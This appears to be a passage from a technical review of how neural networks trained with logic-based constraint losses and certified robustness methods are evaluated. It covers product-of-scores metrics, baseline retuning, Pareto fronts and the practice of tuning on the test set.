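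The loss of accuracy varies with the rule. Another rule required a traffic-sign network to give each group of similar signs either a very high or a very low total probability. Every logic raised constraint security for this rule by at least 25 points, and none lowered accuracy by more than 0.61 points. In the May 2026 results for clothing and footwear, accuracy was 84.4% for QLL with p = 1, 87.4% for the baseline and 86.9% for DL2. On the dice, accuracy was 78.9% for the new logic in the March slides and 85.8% for the baseline.

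Both main comparisons select their best configurations by multiplying accuracy by a second measure, which is constraint security in the 2025 comparison and the verified rate in the 2026 one. This can score a network that few people would want to use as highly as a much more accurate one. For example, a network with 45% accuracy and a verified rate of 40% gets the same score as one with 90% accuracy and a verified rate of 20%.

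In the 2025 results on CIFAR-10, DL2 has an accuracy of 65.54% and a constraint security of 61.69%, and Goguen logic has 52.50% and 79.65%. The products of the two scores are almost equal, at 40.4% and 41.8%, despite a 13-point difference in accuracy. The table marks Goguen as the best, although Gödel logic has a higher product, 50.7%.

Gödel's score is inflated. Its constraint security is 86.08%, but random points satisfy the rule on only 65.08% of the images, so the attack found fewer violations than picking a single point at random. At least 34.9% of the images have a violation, so the true product can't be higher than 38.4%. That is below DL2's 40.4%, though the attack may have missed violations for DL2 too. A product score is higher when the network's logic makes the attack weaker.

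Reporting accuracy and the verified rate separately avoids these problems, but each network is still only one point on the trade-off between them. A larger weight on the logic loss would usually raise the verified rate and lower the accuracy. If network A is more accurate and network B has a higher verified rate, training A with a different weight might have made it better than B on both measures.

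### Giving the baseline the same tuning

Results in certified training depend heavily on these choices. Mao and colleagues reran the main methods with one network design, one verifier and systematic tuning, and corrected errors in earlier implementations. The table compares the certified rates from the original papers with those from the reruns. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

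| Images and radius | Method | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 93.10% | 93.80% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | TAPS | 93.62% | 93.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 52.85% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 63.24% | 64.41% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 17.93% | 22.14% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 20.46% | 20.96% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | TAPS | 20.82% | 21.58% |

Better tuning of the baselines reduced or reversed the small advantages of newer methods but left a large one mostly intact. On MNIST, TAPS's lead over the older IBP shrank from 52 images in 10,000 to 15, and the rerun of IBP beat every published result for the newer methods. On Tiny ImageNet, CROWN-IBP moved from behind SABR and TAPS to ahead of both. On CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP kept a lead of more than eight points over IBP.

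Some of these gains came with lower accuracy. The CROWN-IBP network for CIFAR-10 gained 3.1 points in certified rate over the published one but lost 3.9 points of accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that picking a single configuration for each method hides this trade-off, so they compare Pareto fronts instead. A configuration is on a method's Pareto front if no other configuration of that method does better on accuracy or certified rate without doing worse on the other.

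Each method received 300 trials per benchmark, in three searches of 100. An optimiser proposed the learning rate, training radius, loss weights and many other settings, and fast incomplete verifiers scored each resulting network. A complete verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, then checked a selection of the best networks. In nearly every case, the new fronts contained configurations that beat the earlier results, including those of Mao and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained almost 6 points of accuracy over its best earlier result. At 8/255, all four main methods contributed to the combined front, and the two oldest, IBP and CROWN-IBP, had the best certified rates among the more accurate networks. A comparison using one configuration of each method could have favoured either an old or a new method, depending on the configurations chosen.

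To keep their results comparable with earlier work, Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, which they call a "clearly problematic" but seemingly common practice. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches using a fifth of the training images as a validation set. The resulting fronts were always worse on the test set than those tuned on it. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. Some of the difference may instead come from training on fewer images, if the validation images were removed from the training set.

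This kind of tuning takes a lot of compute, but shorter verification time limits can reduce the amount. On CIFAR-10, cutting the verifier's limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the fronts unchanged and reduced SABR's total verification time at 2/255 from 1,585 hours to 227. Cutting the number of trials worsened the results considerably more.

The May 2026 comparison used the same learning rate and attack settings for every logic, and the training program continually adjusted the weight on the logic loss so that its gradient was half as long as that of the prediction loss. This prevented the researchers from favouring QLL through extra tuning, but shared settings can still suit one logic better than another. One DL2 run reached 49%, which suggests that DL2 can do much better than its average, and perhaps a different weight or more restarts would make such runs common. A fairer test would give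 every logic and an adversarially trained control the same number of trials, and choose among those trials using validation images. In the reruns by Mao and colleagues, certified rates rose by at most about four points. If tuning has a similar effect on logic losses, QLL would still have a large lead over DL2 on clothing and footwear, where the gap is 56 points, but the order of QLL and STL on the dice could easily change.
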